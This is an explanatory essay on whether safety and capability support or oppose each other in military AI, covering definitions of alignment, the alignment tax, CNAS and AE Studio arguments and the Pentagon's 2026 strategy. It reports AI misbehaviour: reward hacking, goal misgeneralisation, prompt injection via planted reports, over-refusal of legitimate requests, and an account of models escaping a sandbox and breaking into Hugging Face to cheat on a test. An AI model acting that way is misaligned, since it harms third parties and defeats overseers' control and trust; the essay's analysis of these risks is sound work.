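# Whether safety and capability support or oppose each other in AI systems, especially in military and security use

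## What safety, capability and usefulness mean for AI in security work

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort and summarise reports, pick out objects in images, write software and help plan operations. A prominent American example is the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir Technologies. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) describes it as the Pentagon's flagship AI software for command and control, battlefield awareness and intelligence fusion, and reports that its use has surged across the US military this year.

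People who build, buy and study AI systems for military and security use disagree about how making them safe affects their military value. Some hold that a system that pursues the goals its users set, even under attack, simply is a good military system. Others hold that safety measures reduce performance, speed or freedom of action, and that a force with serious rivals cannot accept that loss. The disagreement is partly about facts, but a good deal of it arises because the word "safety" covers several things that affect military value in different ways.

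Capability is how well a system can perform a task if it attempts it. Military usefulness is how much the system helps a force carry out its missions, after accounting for errors, refusals, delay and the risk that an enemy compromises it. Suppose one system summarises 100 reports and gets 5 badly wrong, while another declines 10 of them and gets 1 of the rest badly wrong. If only errors and refusals matter, the second system is more useful when an error does more than two and a half times as much harm as a refusal. The 10 refusals aren't evidence about its capability, because it may have been able to summarise those reports.

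### How developers make a language model

Much of the recent interest is in large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Each is a neural network, a huge set of numbers (its parameters, or weights) that turn an input text into a prediction of what comes next. In pretraining, the developer runs huge amounts of text through the network and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its predictions of the next word or piece of a word. Most of the model's general knowledge comes from this stage. Nobody writes the weights by hand, and engineers cannot read them to find out what the model will do in a given situation, as they often can with conventional code.

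After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, they give it sample requests with good answers to imitate. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) says this usually takes tens of thousands of samples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people grade the model's answers and the developer trains a second model to predict those grades. The developer then adjusts the first model's weights to make answers that the second model scores highly more likely. In Constitutional AI, a variant that the company Anthropic popularised, another model does the grading using written principles.

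Developers also reward models directly for finishing tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem or repairing a program. According to *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, a growing share of progress in the leading models has come from this kind of training since late 2024. A typical fault of such training is reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the training signal without doing the intended task. *Off Target* describes an experiment in which human raters, watching through a camera, trained a robotic arm to grasp objects. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it.

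Safety measures can be added at any of these points. Before pretraining, a developer can remove dangerous material from the text. Fine-tuning and human feedback teach the model both to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests, so an experiment on "safety training" may have changed both behaviors. Training that rewards the model for completing tasks needs checks against cheating. After training, the available measures are filters on requests and answers, limits on the files and networks the system can reach, human approval of its actions, and the terms of the customer's contract.

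### Five things called safety

Suppose an AI assistant summarises intelligence reports for a targeting cell, the staff who pick out, check and rank possible targets for strikes. The example is invented, but CDAO has described a project with the US Indo-Pacific Command that was to field "initial targeting agents" within its first year. Overnight, 200 reports come in on one district, and two of them mention that a former barracks now shelters displaced families. In the morning the cell reads a two-page summary that describes the barracks as an enemy position and doesn't mention the families. That omission could have five different causes.

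The summariser may have been aiming at the wrong thing, which is a failure of alignment. *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018) defines an AI as aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. This definition is narrow, and honest mistakes do not count against the AI. An assistant that buys apples because it believes its employer likes them is aligned, even if the employer prefers oranges. Better information would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one. If analysts graded the summariser during training and gave higher marks to summaries that sounded confident, it could have learned to leave out details that complicate the picture. It would then omit the families and other awkward details, and a more capable version would do so more smoothly.

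The assistant may instead have had the right aim but been unreliable. Reliability is how consistently a system gives correct results under the conditions in which it is used. An unreliable summariser might overlook two reports out of 200 on one run and include them on the next. Such errors tend to be scattered, and a supervisor who checks enough summaries against the originals will learn roughly how often they happen. A misaligned summariser's errors all lean in the same direction, and a supervisor who shares the graders' taste for confident prose may not notice them even when checking.

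The two reports may be missing because the system lacked robustness, which is how well performance holds up under unfamiliar conditions or deliberate attack. An enemy could have planted one of the 200 reports, with a line buried in it that instructs any AI reader to disregard a certain source. CDAO calls this indirect prompt injection, the manipulation of a model through material from outside. Robustness can also fail without an attack, for example if the two missing reports were in a dialect or format that rarely appeared in training.

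Misuse safeguards, which are meant to stop a model from helping with harmful acts, could produce the same gap. A model trained to refuse help with attacks on people might well decline to process two reports that describe who sleeps in which part of a building on a target list, and its message saying so might go unnoticed. This would be over-refusal, because the user's request was legitimate. The cell would want the same safeguard if someone were using a stolen login.

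A use restriction is a limit, set by contract or policy, on what the customer may do, and it does not depend on the model's own behaviour. For example, the staff may have withheld the two reports because they came from bulk interception of civilian telephones and the contract forbids feeding such material to the system. The model would have summarised the reports well if it had received them.

The remedies have little in common. Retraining on better grades might cure the first fault, and running the summary twice might catch the slip. Screening incoming documents helps against planted instructions. A version of the model with fewer refusals would have processed the two reports, but it might be no better at ignoring buried instructions. The contract problem needs lawyers. Alignment also depends on whose intentions are meant. A model that refuses the targeting cell's request exactly as its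 developer trained it to is aligned with the developer but, on that request, not with the cell.

### The Pentagon's vocabulary

Official American usage divides these concepts differently. CDAO's lexicon defines alignment as "a measure of whether artificial intelligence models represent human preferences or values". It lists the term under ethics and governance, and a companion entry on the "alignment problem" concerns answers that fail to match people's moral or aesthetic preferences. CNAS, whose paper argues that trust is becoming the main limit on military AI, uses the word in the narrower sense of pursuing intended objectives and mentions the difference in a note. The broader sense has a respectable history, since Christiano himself once used "the alignment problem" to mean building systems that share human preferences and values.

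The definition of "alignment" matters because the word now appears in policy. In its January 2026 AI strategy, which CNAS quotes, the Pentagon judged that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but it did not define alignment. An officer who looks the word up in the lexicon could think the Pentagon is tolerating software whose answers conflict with someone's values. Under the CNAS definition, the Pentagon is accepting systems that may pursue the wrong objective.

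The lexicon's term "governable" comes closer to the narrow sense. A governable system fulfils its intended functions, can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can be switched off if it misbehaves. The lexicon also treats misuse safeguards as part of alignment, since it defines jailbreaks as prompts that get a model to override its "alignment safeguards". *A Common Language for Responsible AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended that the Pentagon bring its terms into line with those of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body. The Pentagon would have replaced "governable" with "safe" and adopted NIST's "robustness" unchanged.

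In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced, and CDAO has since become the Super Intelligence Office. Recent documents may therefore use a different term for the same technology. Vincent notes that the new term marks no technical milestone and leaves existing AI regulations as they were.

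### Three ways safety and capability could be related

If safety and capability are the same property, no change to a system could affect one without the other, and one clear counterexample would refute the idea. Some definitions rule out a counterexample in advance. The AI Alliance, a consortium of companies and research bodies, counts the quality and utility of results as part of alignment in its glossary, so a useless answer is misaligned by definition and no experiment could show otherwise. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) partly does the same by requiring an aligned agent to understand its user's intentions and "robustly achieve" them, which makes robustness and some competence part of alignment. On Christiano's definition, the buyer of apples is aligned but wrong, so the two properties are distinct and whether they occur together is an open question.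 Anyone who claims that alignment is the same thing as capability needs a definition that allows the claim to be false.

Safety and capability might instead be separate properties that help each other. Evidence for this would be a change aimed at one that also improves the other. For example, if a developer closes the loopholes in a coding reward and the model then writes more programs that pass tests it has not seen, removing misalignment has improved performance. A correlation between safety and capability across models on the market is much weaker evidence, because a rich developer with good engineers may be improving each separately.

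Safety and capability might instead trade off. Evidence for this would be that, with the same starting model and the same budget of computing and staff time, more safety brings less capability and no known method does better on both. The last condition matters because crude refusal training can do damage that a better technique avoids, in which case the technique caused the loss. The budget matters too, because a loss of performance that extra computing can repair becomes a financial cost.

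Researchers call such costs the alignment tax. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the phrase to a talk that Paul Christiano gave in San Francisco in August 2019, crediting the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano meant the gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what its owner wants and one that is competent, "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". In the abstract of the talk's text version, *Current work in AI alignment* (2020), he expects that competence might improve with time while alignment remains a separate challenge. Commenting on Christiano's post *AI alignment landscape* (2019), which shared the slides, the researcher Rohin Shah observed that the tax applied to alignment and not to competence.

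LessWrong's wiki entry *Alignment Tax* explains that the tax can be extra developer time, extra computing or lost performance. If there is no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. At the other extreme, aligning a system destroys all its performance, so the choice is between an unaligned system and none. The tax can also be negative, when safety work improves performance. EA Forum's *alignment tax* gives Christiano's two responses to a positive tax. One is to get developers to accept it, through persuasion or agreement among them, and the other is to do research that reduces it.

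Usage has since become looser. Wiktionary's definition refers to aligning AI with "human ethics and morality", which is closer to the Pentagon's usage than to alignment with an owner's wishes. Under that definition, the work a targeting cell loses when an AI refuses its requests counts as alignment tax. It doesn't count under Christiano's definition if the cell is the operator, because aligning an AI with its operator doesn't involve refusing what the operator wants.

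### What sets security work apart

Robustness matters more in security work than in most offices because adversaries are actively trying to make the AI fail. They study a system, feed it false material and change their habits once they learn what it recognises. CNAS adds that war produces novel situations in any case, and that faults hidden during testing are most likely to surface there.

Errors in military systems killed people long before language models existed. In 1991, a timing fault in a Patriot missile battery let an Iraqi Scud through, and 28 American soldiers died. Delay can also do harm. A civilian user whose question is needlessly refused rewords it and loses a minute. A targeting cell may not have that minute, and for the same reason it may skip the check that would have caught a wrong summary. Time pressure therefore makes both over-refusal and unreliability more harmful.

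Secrecy limits who can find a model's faults. Developers may never see the classified material that their model handles badly, and outsiders see even less. When Vincent asked in November 2026 who was directing the Maven programme, Pentagon spokespersons did not directly answer.

Developers have mostly trained models to be helpful, honest and harmless. CNAS points out that security agencies routinely need behaviour that conflicts with each of these aims, such as withholding information from a user who lacks clearance, deceiving an enemy, or using force with discrimination. Identifying the occupants of a building can be part of a murder or a lawful duty, depending on who asks and under what orders, and it may be impossible to tell which from the text of the request. Training a model to refuse all such requests is fairly easy. The armed forces need a model that carries them out only for authorised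 people, which CNAS judges to be a meaningfully harder problem.

### What the evidence can show

Training experiments give the best evidence of cause because they compare a model before and after a safety measure, but they seldom use military tasks. Attack experiments make a similar comparison for robustness, between performance under attack and performance on ordinary inputs. Tests of refusals in military and cyber work measure how much misuse safeguards hinder legitimate users, but not whether the model is aligned in the narrow sense. Comparisons across many models can show whether safety and capability rise together, but not why. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be under test, makes every test of behaviour a weaker guide to how the model behaves in use.

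The record of military use comes from real conditions, which experiments lack, but it is patchy and partly secret. It also rarely includes what would have happened with a safer or a less restricted system. The early 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is mainly evidence about what a military customer would give up to be free of use restrictions and what a developer would give up to keep them.

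## The argument that alignment and robustness make military AI useful

The case for counting safety as part of military strength starts from how much a force lets an AI system see and do. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. A force gains from an AI system only as far as it can give the system access to information and authority to act.
2. It can give access and authority only if the system will do what the force intends, even under attack and in unfamiliar conditions.
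3. A system that does what the force intends is aligned with the force, and one that keeps doing so under attack and in unfamiliar conditions is robust.
4. A force therefore gains from an AI system only as far as the system is aligned and robust.

Even if all four steps are true, an aligned, robust system is not necessarily the same thing as a militarily useful one, although some advocates go further and equate the two. The steps also leave out misuse safeguards and use restrictions, so an officer could accept all four and still regard a model's refusals as a nuisance.

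### Access and authority

CNAS makes the fullest case for the opening steps of the argument. Until recently, the limit on military use was that models weren't good enough to analyse complex intelligence or plan an operation. CNAS expects trust to become the limit as models improve. Agencies currently let an intelligence system see only part of their data, let a planning system propose decisions but not carry them out, and run cyber systems in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) with people watching. These restrictions make the systems less useful, because an analyst's assistant could do more with wider access to data and a cyber system would work best with direct access to the open internet.

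A more capable model may not save time if someone still has to check all its work. Suppose an AI logistics assistant drafts 50 supply orders and an officer spends three minutes checking each one. The checking takes two and a half hours, however quickly the model writes. If the officer had good reason to check only one order in ten, checking would take 15 minutes.

Militaries also stop using equipment they distrust. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that the US military effectively took its Patriot batteries offline for the rest of the 2003 invasion of Iraq after they shot down friendly aircraft.

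Step 2 makes more sense as a claim about when access is worth giving than about when a force "can" give it. Nothing physically stops a force from giving authority to a system it has reason to distrust, and the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy accepts imperfect alignment for the sake of speed. Suppose that extra access brings a gain G if the system behaves as intended and a loss L if it doesn't, and that p is the chance that it doesn't. Giving access is worthwhile on average when (1 − p)G is greater than pL, that is, when p is less than G/(G + L). If L equals G, a system that behaves as intended slightly more than half the time is worth using. If L is 99 times G, p has to be below 1 per cent.

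How much alignment a force needs therefore depends on the job, and drafting leave forms requires only a modest amount. CNAS singles out two areas where the loss from a failure, L, could be enormous because the failure may be irreversible. One is cyber work, where a model might copy itself to outside computers and run there outside its operators' control. The other is AI research, where a misaligned model that writes training data or evaluates its successors could pass its faults on to them.

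A force can also reduce L without improving the model, for example by monitoring it or requiring human approval for risky actions. CNAS recommends exercises in which a team plays a misaligned model with access to email or code and looks for ways to do harm that the controls miss. A force with good controls might get a lot of work out of a system it doesn't fully trust. Defenders of the argument can answer that most controls either restrict the system's access or take up staff time, which reduces the value that access was supposed to bring. That is a fair answer, but it supports only the weaker claim that alignment is the most efficient way, rather than the only way, to get a useful system in demanding jobs.

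### Why misalignment differs from unreliability

The calculation above assumes that someone can estimate p. Testers can do this for ordinary unreliability by running a system many times and counting the failures, and decades of such work have made conventional military software fairly dependable. CNAS gives three reasons to doubt that misalignment is just another kind of unreliability, which the same testing would measure and better models would gradually fix.

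More capability can make misalignment worse. A system that merely lacks skill gets better results as its skill improves, but if a targeting system has learned to pick the wrong targets, more skill may only make it better at finding them.

Misalignment can also go undetected during development. CNAS describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to run obstacle courses and reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand edge. It had learned to go right rather than to get the coin, because training never distinguished the two. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Thousands more runs on the original courses would have produced a perfect score without giving a useful estimate of p. CNAS suggests that a system trained for tactical success could similarly have learned nothing about the risk of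 escalation.

Finally, errors from misalignment are more likely to compound. An imperfect logistics program wastes some supplies and may correct itself, but a misaligned one keeps working towards the wrong goal and could create a weakness throughout the supply system. It is also more likely to resist correction.

These are differences in principle, and the targeting and logistics cases are hypothetical. CNAS also reports that some newer models were both more capable and less prone to misbehave than their predecessors, so greater capability doesn't always make misbehavior worse. But it can, as it did in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two of its models in a sandbox with no internet access. According to CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), the models looked for a way to cheat. They found previously unknown software flaws, moved through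 OpenAI's network to a computer with an internet connection, and worked out that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, probably held the answers. They then broke into its systems, partly with stolen passwords.

A weaker model with the same tendency to cheat would have stayed in the sandbox. The skills these models used to get out are the ones a military cyber unit would want to buy. The damage was limited, but OpenAI seems not to have known about the break-in until about a week later, when Hugging Face described it publicly.

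CNAS thinks misalignment may be even more likely in military settings, both because wartime conditions are novel and because training data includes many stories about military AI turning on its operators, which models may imitate. This is a conjecture, and CNAS acknowledges that researchers have done little work on whether a military setting changes how models behave.

### Protecting the force from its own users

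A real force has many users, some of whom will be disloyal, unwell or impostors, but the numbered steps treat it as one operator with one set of intentions. Defense One's *Military AI needs guardrails*, by Mieke Eoyang, a former Pentagon official responsible for cyber policy, bases its argument on this variety of users. Eoyang accepts that some civilian safeguards must be removed, because a model that discourages its users from killing people does not suit an organisation whose mission includes lethal force. But Eoyang argues that removing every safeguard without replacing any would expose the force to harm from its own people and from anyone who can pass for them.

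The threat from outsiders is familiar. Chinese hacking campaigns such as Volt Typhoon have used legitimate users' stolen credentials, and an intruder with such credentials could use an AI system already running inside the Pentagon. As an example of an insider threat, Eoyang imagines a disgruntled service member who asks an AI for a plan to evade security and sell classified data. Edward Snowden needed years to learn the National Security Agency's systems, but an AI trained on network designs could help a novice find the gaps in them. Eoyang also imagines someone on watch over nuclear weapons who has become convinced, through long conversations with chatbots, that the world is a simulation.

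A perfectly obedient system would help a thief or a disgruntled sergeant as readily as anyone else. A military force therefore needs a system that serves the institution and sometimes refuses its user's requests, so some safeguards against misuse are part of aligning the system with the force. Pentagon leaders appear to accept part of this argument. Stassis (2026) reports in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is concerned about the weaponisation of models and wants developers to protect them.

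Eoyang wants the Pentagon to decide which requests a system should block, which it should redirect and which it should report to commanders at once. CNAS, however, lists inappropriate whistleblowing among the ways a misaligned model might behave. In both cases the system could send the same message about a user to someone else, and whether that is a safeguard or a fault depends on whether the force authorised it.

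Eoyang offers scenarios and a few real incidents but doesn't measure how often military safeguards would stop a genuine threat or obstruct an honest officer. The best reply to the worry about obstruction is the range of system responses Eoyang proposes, because a system that notifies a commander instead of refusing outright can let the user keep working.

### The claim that alignment research speeds up capability

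AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, makes a more ambitious version of the argument. *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, by its chief executive (Rosenblatt, 2025), contends that work on alignment makes models perform better and that developers who neglect it will fall behind. *Can the U.S. Trust AI With National Security?* (Rosenblatt and Berg, 2025), a shorter statement of the case published in The Wall Street Journal in December 2025, says that "alignment research accelerates AI capabilities". Rosenblatt and Berg want the Pentagon to require alignment research in its major AI contracts. AE Studio would presumably gain from that requirement, which is a reason to look closely at the evidence.

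Rosenblatt cites ten research papers, which vary in how well they support the claim. The most helpful one describes Aligner, a small model that corrects a larger model's answers and made them more helpful, more honest and less harmful. Several others are about getting more answers right, for instance by training models to criticise wrong solutions to mathematics problems or by marking each step of a solution. Those methods work, but solving more mathematics problems is an ordinary gain in capability that developers would want even if nobody worried about alignment. Another paper tests ways to limit the general ability that a model loses in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the preference training described earlier. Averaging the model's weights from before and after training gave the best balance between alignment and general ability, which implies that the training had reduced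 general ability.

The ten papers undermine "the blanket assumption that safety is always a drain", as Rosenblatt says, but they don't establish the essay's later, stronger conclusion that alignment is, on balance, not a drain. As Rosenblatt describes them, none of the papers tested a military task.

#### The F-16

Both AE Studio articles compare alignment to the design of the F-16 fighter. The F-16's champions, known as the Fighter Mafia, insisted on a light aircraft that could change speed, height and direction quickly. Senior officers, who favoured heavier and more heavily armed aircraft, thought this naive. The F-16 beat those aircraft in aerial combat, and air forces around the world bought it. Rosenblatt concludes that a constraint that seems idealistic can prove to be an advantage.

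Low weight directly helps an aircraft manoeuvre, so the constraint and the performance were physically connected. Whether alignment is connected to AI performance in the same way is the question in dispute. AE Studio also published much of the same essay as *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI*, with clean energy in place of the military comparison, which suggests that it chose the analogy to suit the audience. The F-16 offers a closer parallel than the one Rosenblatt draws. Its designers made it slightly unstable in flight so that it would manoeuvre better, and relied on a flight computer to keep it under control. The control system was separate from the performance, but it made it possible to use performance that a pilot could not have managed unaided, which resembles CNAS's argument about trust.

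Constraints can help other weapons for reasons that have little to do with safety. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, a US Army War College article, examines the Lancet, a Russian drone that loiters over an area before diving onto a target. Each costs $30,000 to $35,000, and open-source trackers counted roughly 2,800 strikes through mid-2024, often on equipment worth millions. The article credits constraints of cost and speed, and faults American buyers for favoring measures such as accuracy and reliability over operational ones. A defender of alignment can reply that a Lancet that misses wastes one cheap drone, so L is small, whereas a misaligned agent inside a command network could do far more damage. This is sound but applies only to systems with wide access.

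*The New Iron Triangle*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), gives a more modest and better example. It describes how Kessel Run, the US Air Force's software factory, put developers, security staff and IT staff in a single team and delivered war-planning software to users within months. ARI attributes the speed to the early work on security. This was conventional software, but it shows how safety work can save time.

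#### Preference training

Rosenblatt's other comparison is with RLHF, which researchers developed partly to make models less toxic and dangerous. The leading developers now all use it because customers prefer the results. AE Studio had already used RLHF as its main example in *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a more cautious essay from September 2024. It observed that GPT-4 after this training was far more useful and far more aligned than the base model, whereas an alignment tax would have made it less useful.

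Readers of that essay raised good objections. One pointed out that "useful" and "aligned" mean nearly the same thing in this comparison, since a model that ignores instructions is neither. The same reader said that if there were a real alignment tax, the raw model would be reluctant to work but would occasionally write professional code, perhaps with a flaw deliberately hidden in it, while the trained model would reliably write clean code at a beginner's level. Another reader noted that the training teaches a model both to answer requests and to decline dangerous ones. The first lesson may account for all the gain in usefulness, while the second slightly reduces it. A third reader suspected that a model trained only to be helpful, with no preference for harmless answers, would be at least as capable.

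AE Studio replied by distinguishing methods that developers can use for either safety or capability from methods that inherently improve both. It hopes to find more of the second kind. It concedes that developers using these methods would still sometimes have to choose between a little more performance and a little more alignment, but they would give up less of one to get more of the other. This is a much stronger position than the claim that alignment never reduces performance, and experiments can test it.

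RLHF has another weakness as an example for military buyers. It fits a model to the preferences of its graders, who usually work for the developer. Its success with the public shows that civilian customers share the preferences of civilian graders, but an intelligence officer may want something else.

#### China

Rosenblatt and Berg also argue that Beijing has recognized the value of alignment and Washington has not. They write that Chinese policy has called for "safe, reliable and controllable" AI since the country's 2017 AI plan, and that Chinese military strategists stress that systems must remain under operational command. They add that China launched an $8.2 billion AI investment fund in January 2025.

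That shows that Chinese officials say they want control, as almost any government would. It doesn't show that they expect alignment research to speed up capability, and Rosenblatt and Berg don't say how much of the fund will go to that research. In *National Security & Defense*, a talk to a policy gathering in Washington, Kelly (2025) doubts that Chinese practice would follow doctrine in a crisis. Chinese leaders have complained that some of their own commanders cannot judge a situation, make operational decisions or manage the unexpected. Kelly wonders whether Xi Jinping might come to trust AI more than his generals, despite the doctrine. If that happened and the AI failed, the damage would show that controllability matters, but also that China's policy had not secured it.

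#### If it pays, why don't developers do it?

If alignment work makes better products, as AE Studio claims, competing companies should do plenty of it without encouragement. But Rosenblatt and Berg say that private laboratories leave critical security problems unsolved because those problems lack commercial importance, and they ask the government to pay. CNAS also expects developers to underinvest.

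The two positions are compatible if the benefits of alignment come late or buyers can't see them. CNAS describes fierce competition for market share that rewards visible superiority, and says that outsiders struggle to judge whether a developer's alignment work is adequate. A fault that would appear only in a war won't affect this year's sales. But this would mean that developers pay for alignment work now and someone else, possibly the armed forces, benefits later.

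### From necessary to identical

Even if every numbered step holds, the argument shows only that military usefulness requires alignment and robustness, not that they are the same thing as usefulness. Center for AI Policy's *You Can't Win the AI Arms Race Without Better Alignment* (2024), an early statement of the argument by an American advocacy group, calls AI safety "a required element of geopolitical power" and says that a misaligned AI is as useless as a misaligned nuclear missile. But a missile with perfect guidance also needs range and a warhead. Similarly, a model that can only sort mail has little military value, even if it always tries to do what its operator wants and resists every attack.

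Imperfectly aligned systems can also be useful. According to Foreign Policy, AI tools helped American forces combine intelligence, rank targets and assemble strike packages in the 2026 war with Iran, in which those forces struck more than 13,000 targets. The Center for AI Policy was thinking mainly of future systems that could do years of military research in months. Its missile comparison may suit those systems better, because a system that powerful could do its owner grave harm.

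Like the AI Alliance's glossary, Rosenblatt and Berg's article narrows the gap between safety and capability by how it defines its terms. It defines alignment as keeping a system's objectives and reasoning stable and faithful to its mission in new situations, over long periods and under hostile pressure. This definition includes much of reliability and robustness, and so a large part of what a commander would call useful. The gap also narrows if "capabilities" is defined broadly. *Alignment and capabilities*, a post on the EA Forum, points out that if the word means anything that makes an AI more useful, alignment research is by definition capabilities research. But it is a very small part of that research, which also includes cheaper chips and better training methods that contribute nothing to alignment. Rosenblatt comes closest to equating the two in saying that "behaving in a reliably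 aligned way may be just another capability", but that would still make alignment only one of the many capabilities that make a system useful.

The best defence of the argument is that improving alignment and robustness can make a system more useful, even though they are not the same thing as usefulness. Let C be the value of the work a system can do and T the value of the work its users are willing to trust it with. To a first approximation, the force gets the smaller of the two. If C is 100 and T is 30, raising T to 40 adds 10, while raising C to 200 adds nothing. A buyer in that position could treat "more aligned and robust" and "more useful" as the same thing for practical purposes. This is roughly what CNAS means when it says the decisive edge will go to whoever can deploy systems they can rely on. If T is already larger than C, more trust adds nothing and the force needs a more capable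 model.

Which of the two is smaller will vary from one job to the next. CNAS presents the change as still to come, and its example of a system ready for wider authority depends on further progress. Models have improved quickly since CNAS wrote, which helps its case. The formula leaves out CNAS's warning that a rise in C can lower T, because a misaligned system deserves less trust as it becomes more capable.

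### Useful to one side, dangerous to others

Aligning an AI system with a military force protects the force from its own system, but does not protect the people the force intends to harm. A perfectly obedient targeting system would work equally well for an army that attacks civilians and one that spares them, and under the definition used here it would be fully aligned with either.

Critics take this as a reason to distrust the whole vocabulary of alignment and safety. Salvaggio (2026), in *America's First War in Age of LLMs Exposes Myth of AI Alignment*, cites reports that American officers consulted Anthropic's model Claude about targeting in the war with Iran, which Salvaggio says has produced apparent atrocities. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) criticises what it calls "safety revisionism", the replacement of established safety methods and terms with vague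 ones that favour rapid military adoption. Established safety engineering sets a limit on acceptable risk before a system goes into use, and usually includes harm to bystanders in that risk. A supplier can show that a system follows orders without showing that it meets such a limit.

Defenders have a good reply when an army means to obey the laws of war. Such an army intends its systems to obey them too, so a system that misreads the rules of engagement or collects intelligence illegally has failed to do what the army intended. CNAS lists both failures among its concerns. Aligning a system with this army's intentions therefore also restrains the system. The reply doesn't apply to people who face an army without those intentions, or to citizens whose own government wants to spy on them. Their safety depends on law, on politics and perhaps on what developers refuse to sell.

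A model can also be safe by civilian standards but poorly suited to a military force. Making it more helpful, honest and harmless by those standards could make it less willing to help plan a feint. Claims that alignment makes military AI useful therefore hold only for alignment with the force using it, and much of the existing research is about other kinds of alignment.

CNAS replies that forces already expect their people to keep secrets and to deceive only where authorised. An intelligence officer, for example, lies to the enemy but is expected to tell superiors the truth. Leading developers have begun to write specifications that rank sources of authority and to train their models to apply the ranking in context. This might let a model deceive only when someone with the right authority orders it. CNAS also warns that a model's habits of deception or rule-breaking could spread into work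 where nobody authorised them. Someone with a stolen login could also get around the ranking, though better identity checks outside the model would help with that without reducing the model's ability.

### Fit within a team

The arguments so far all concern properties of the AI system, which Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, thinks is the wrong unit of analysis. Pfaff, who directs strategic research at the US Army War College, accepts that reliability is a reasonable standard for a system that identifies enemy vehicles, since people can check its identifications and retrain it if they are wrong. Reliability is also a fair guide for systems that describe current conditions or summarise information. It works badly for a system that proposes plans or predicts what an enemy will do, because a plan may fail even if it was the best one available, or succeed even if it rested on a spurious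 pattern in the data.

Pfaff borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data can help to find, and mysteries, which have no right answer. The position of an enemy battery is a puzzle, but the enemy commander's actions next week are closer to a mystery, and a score for past accuracy is little help in deciding whether to act on a prediction of them.

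Reliable systems may also weaken the people who use them. Citing work by John Zerilli and colleagues, Pfaff warns that staff who only watch a display lose attention and skill, and come to accept the output of a usually reliable machine. AI can then be most dangerous when it is most reliable. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a system gets 5 assessments in 100 wrong and an alert staff catches 4, so one error reaches the commander. A better system gets only 3 wrong, but the staff has relaxed and catches 1, so two errors reach the commander. Pfaff's argument is conceptual and includes no trial showing how often this happens. If it happens at all, giving a system more authority as it improves could make the whole force worse at its job, contrary to the spirit of step 1.

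Pfaff proposes "fit" in place of reliability, which staffs would reassess in each decision cycle. They would judge whether the system presents relevant information clearly, whether people and machine together produce plausible explanations, and whether those explanations lead to timely action and get revised when events contradict them. The approach draws on the Air Force theorist John Boyd, who held that armed forces survive by breaking up their old picture of the world and building a better one.

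A defender of the original argument can accept nearly all of this. Fit matters for usefulness, but that is compatible with step 4, in which alignment and robustness are only necessary conditions. The drift of attention is partly a training and staffing problem, and a force could counter it by planting known errors in exercises to see whether anyone notices. Pfaff's criticism also concerns reliability, which CNAS distinguishes from alignment. Alignment may matter more where Pfaff says reliability runs out. If a staff cannot check a forecast of enemy intentions, it has more need to know whether the system was trying to inform the commander or had learned to tell commanders what they like to hear.

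## The argument that safety constraints cost performance and flexibility

A commander can want trustworthy systems and still think that the usual ways of making them trustworthy sacrifice too much performance and flexibility. Critics raise four separate objections. Safety training may make a model less capable. A capable model may refuse tasks that its user is entitled to assign. Testing and approval delay deployment while the system becomes outdated. And a company that limits how customers use its model gains some control over military operations. Solving one of these problems can leave the others in place. For example, a model that never refuses a task can still take a year to approve, and the company that built it can still withdraw it.

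### The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), sent its senior leaders an AI strategy that makes this argument policy. He describes military AI as a race that will last for the foreseeable future and concludes that "speed wins" (Department of War, 2026). He tells the department to manage cycle time and adoption rates as "decisive variables" and to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". He gives no estimate of either risk, and he applies the judgement to every use of AI, from office paperwork to "kill chain execution", even though the harm from misalignment varies greatly between uses.

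The memo therefore requires the Pentagon's AI office to arrange with suppliers to field the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and buyers must treat this as a primary criterion. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that doesn't come from statute. The memo's list of "blockers" includes testing, certification, contracting and the authorisation to operate, the security approval a system needs before it can run on a government network. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Hegseth gave a speech at SpaceX three days after the memo, in which he said the department now treats barriers in testing and approval as "operational risks", so a late system counts as a risk just as a faulty one does.

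The memo's passage on responsible AI calls for "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism". It bans models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with objectively truthful answers, and orders benchmarks of objectivity within 90 days. It also requires models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. It gave officials 180 days to add "any lawful use" language to every contract for AI services, a demand that led to litigation with Anthropic. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) notes that the memo never mentions AI ethics but doesn't rescind the Pentagon's stated preference for meaningful human control over autonomous weapons. Commanders could interpret this combination in different ways.

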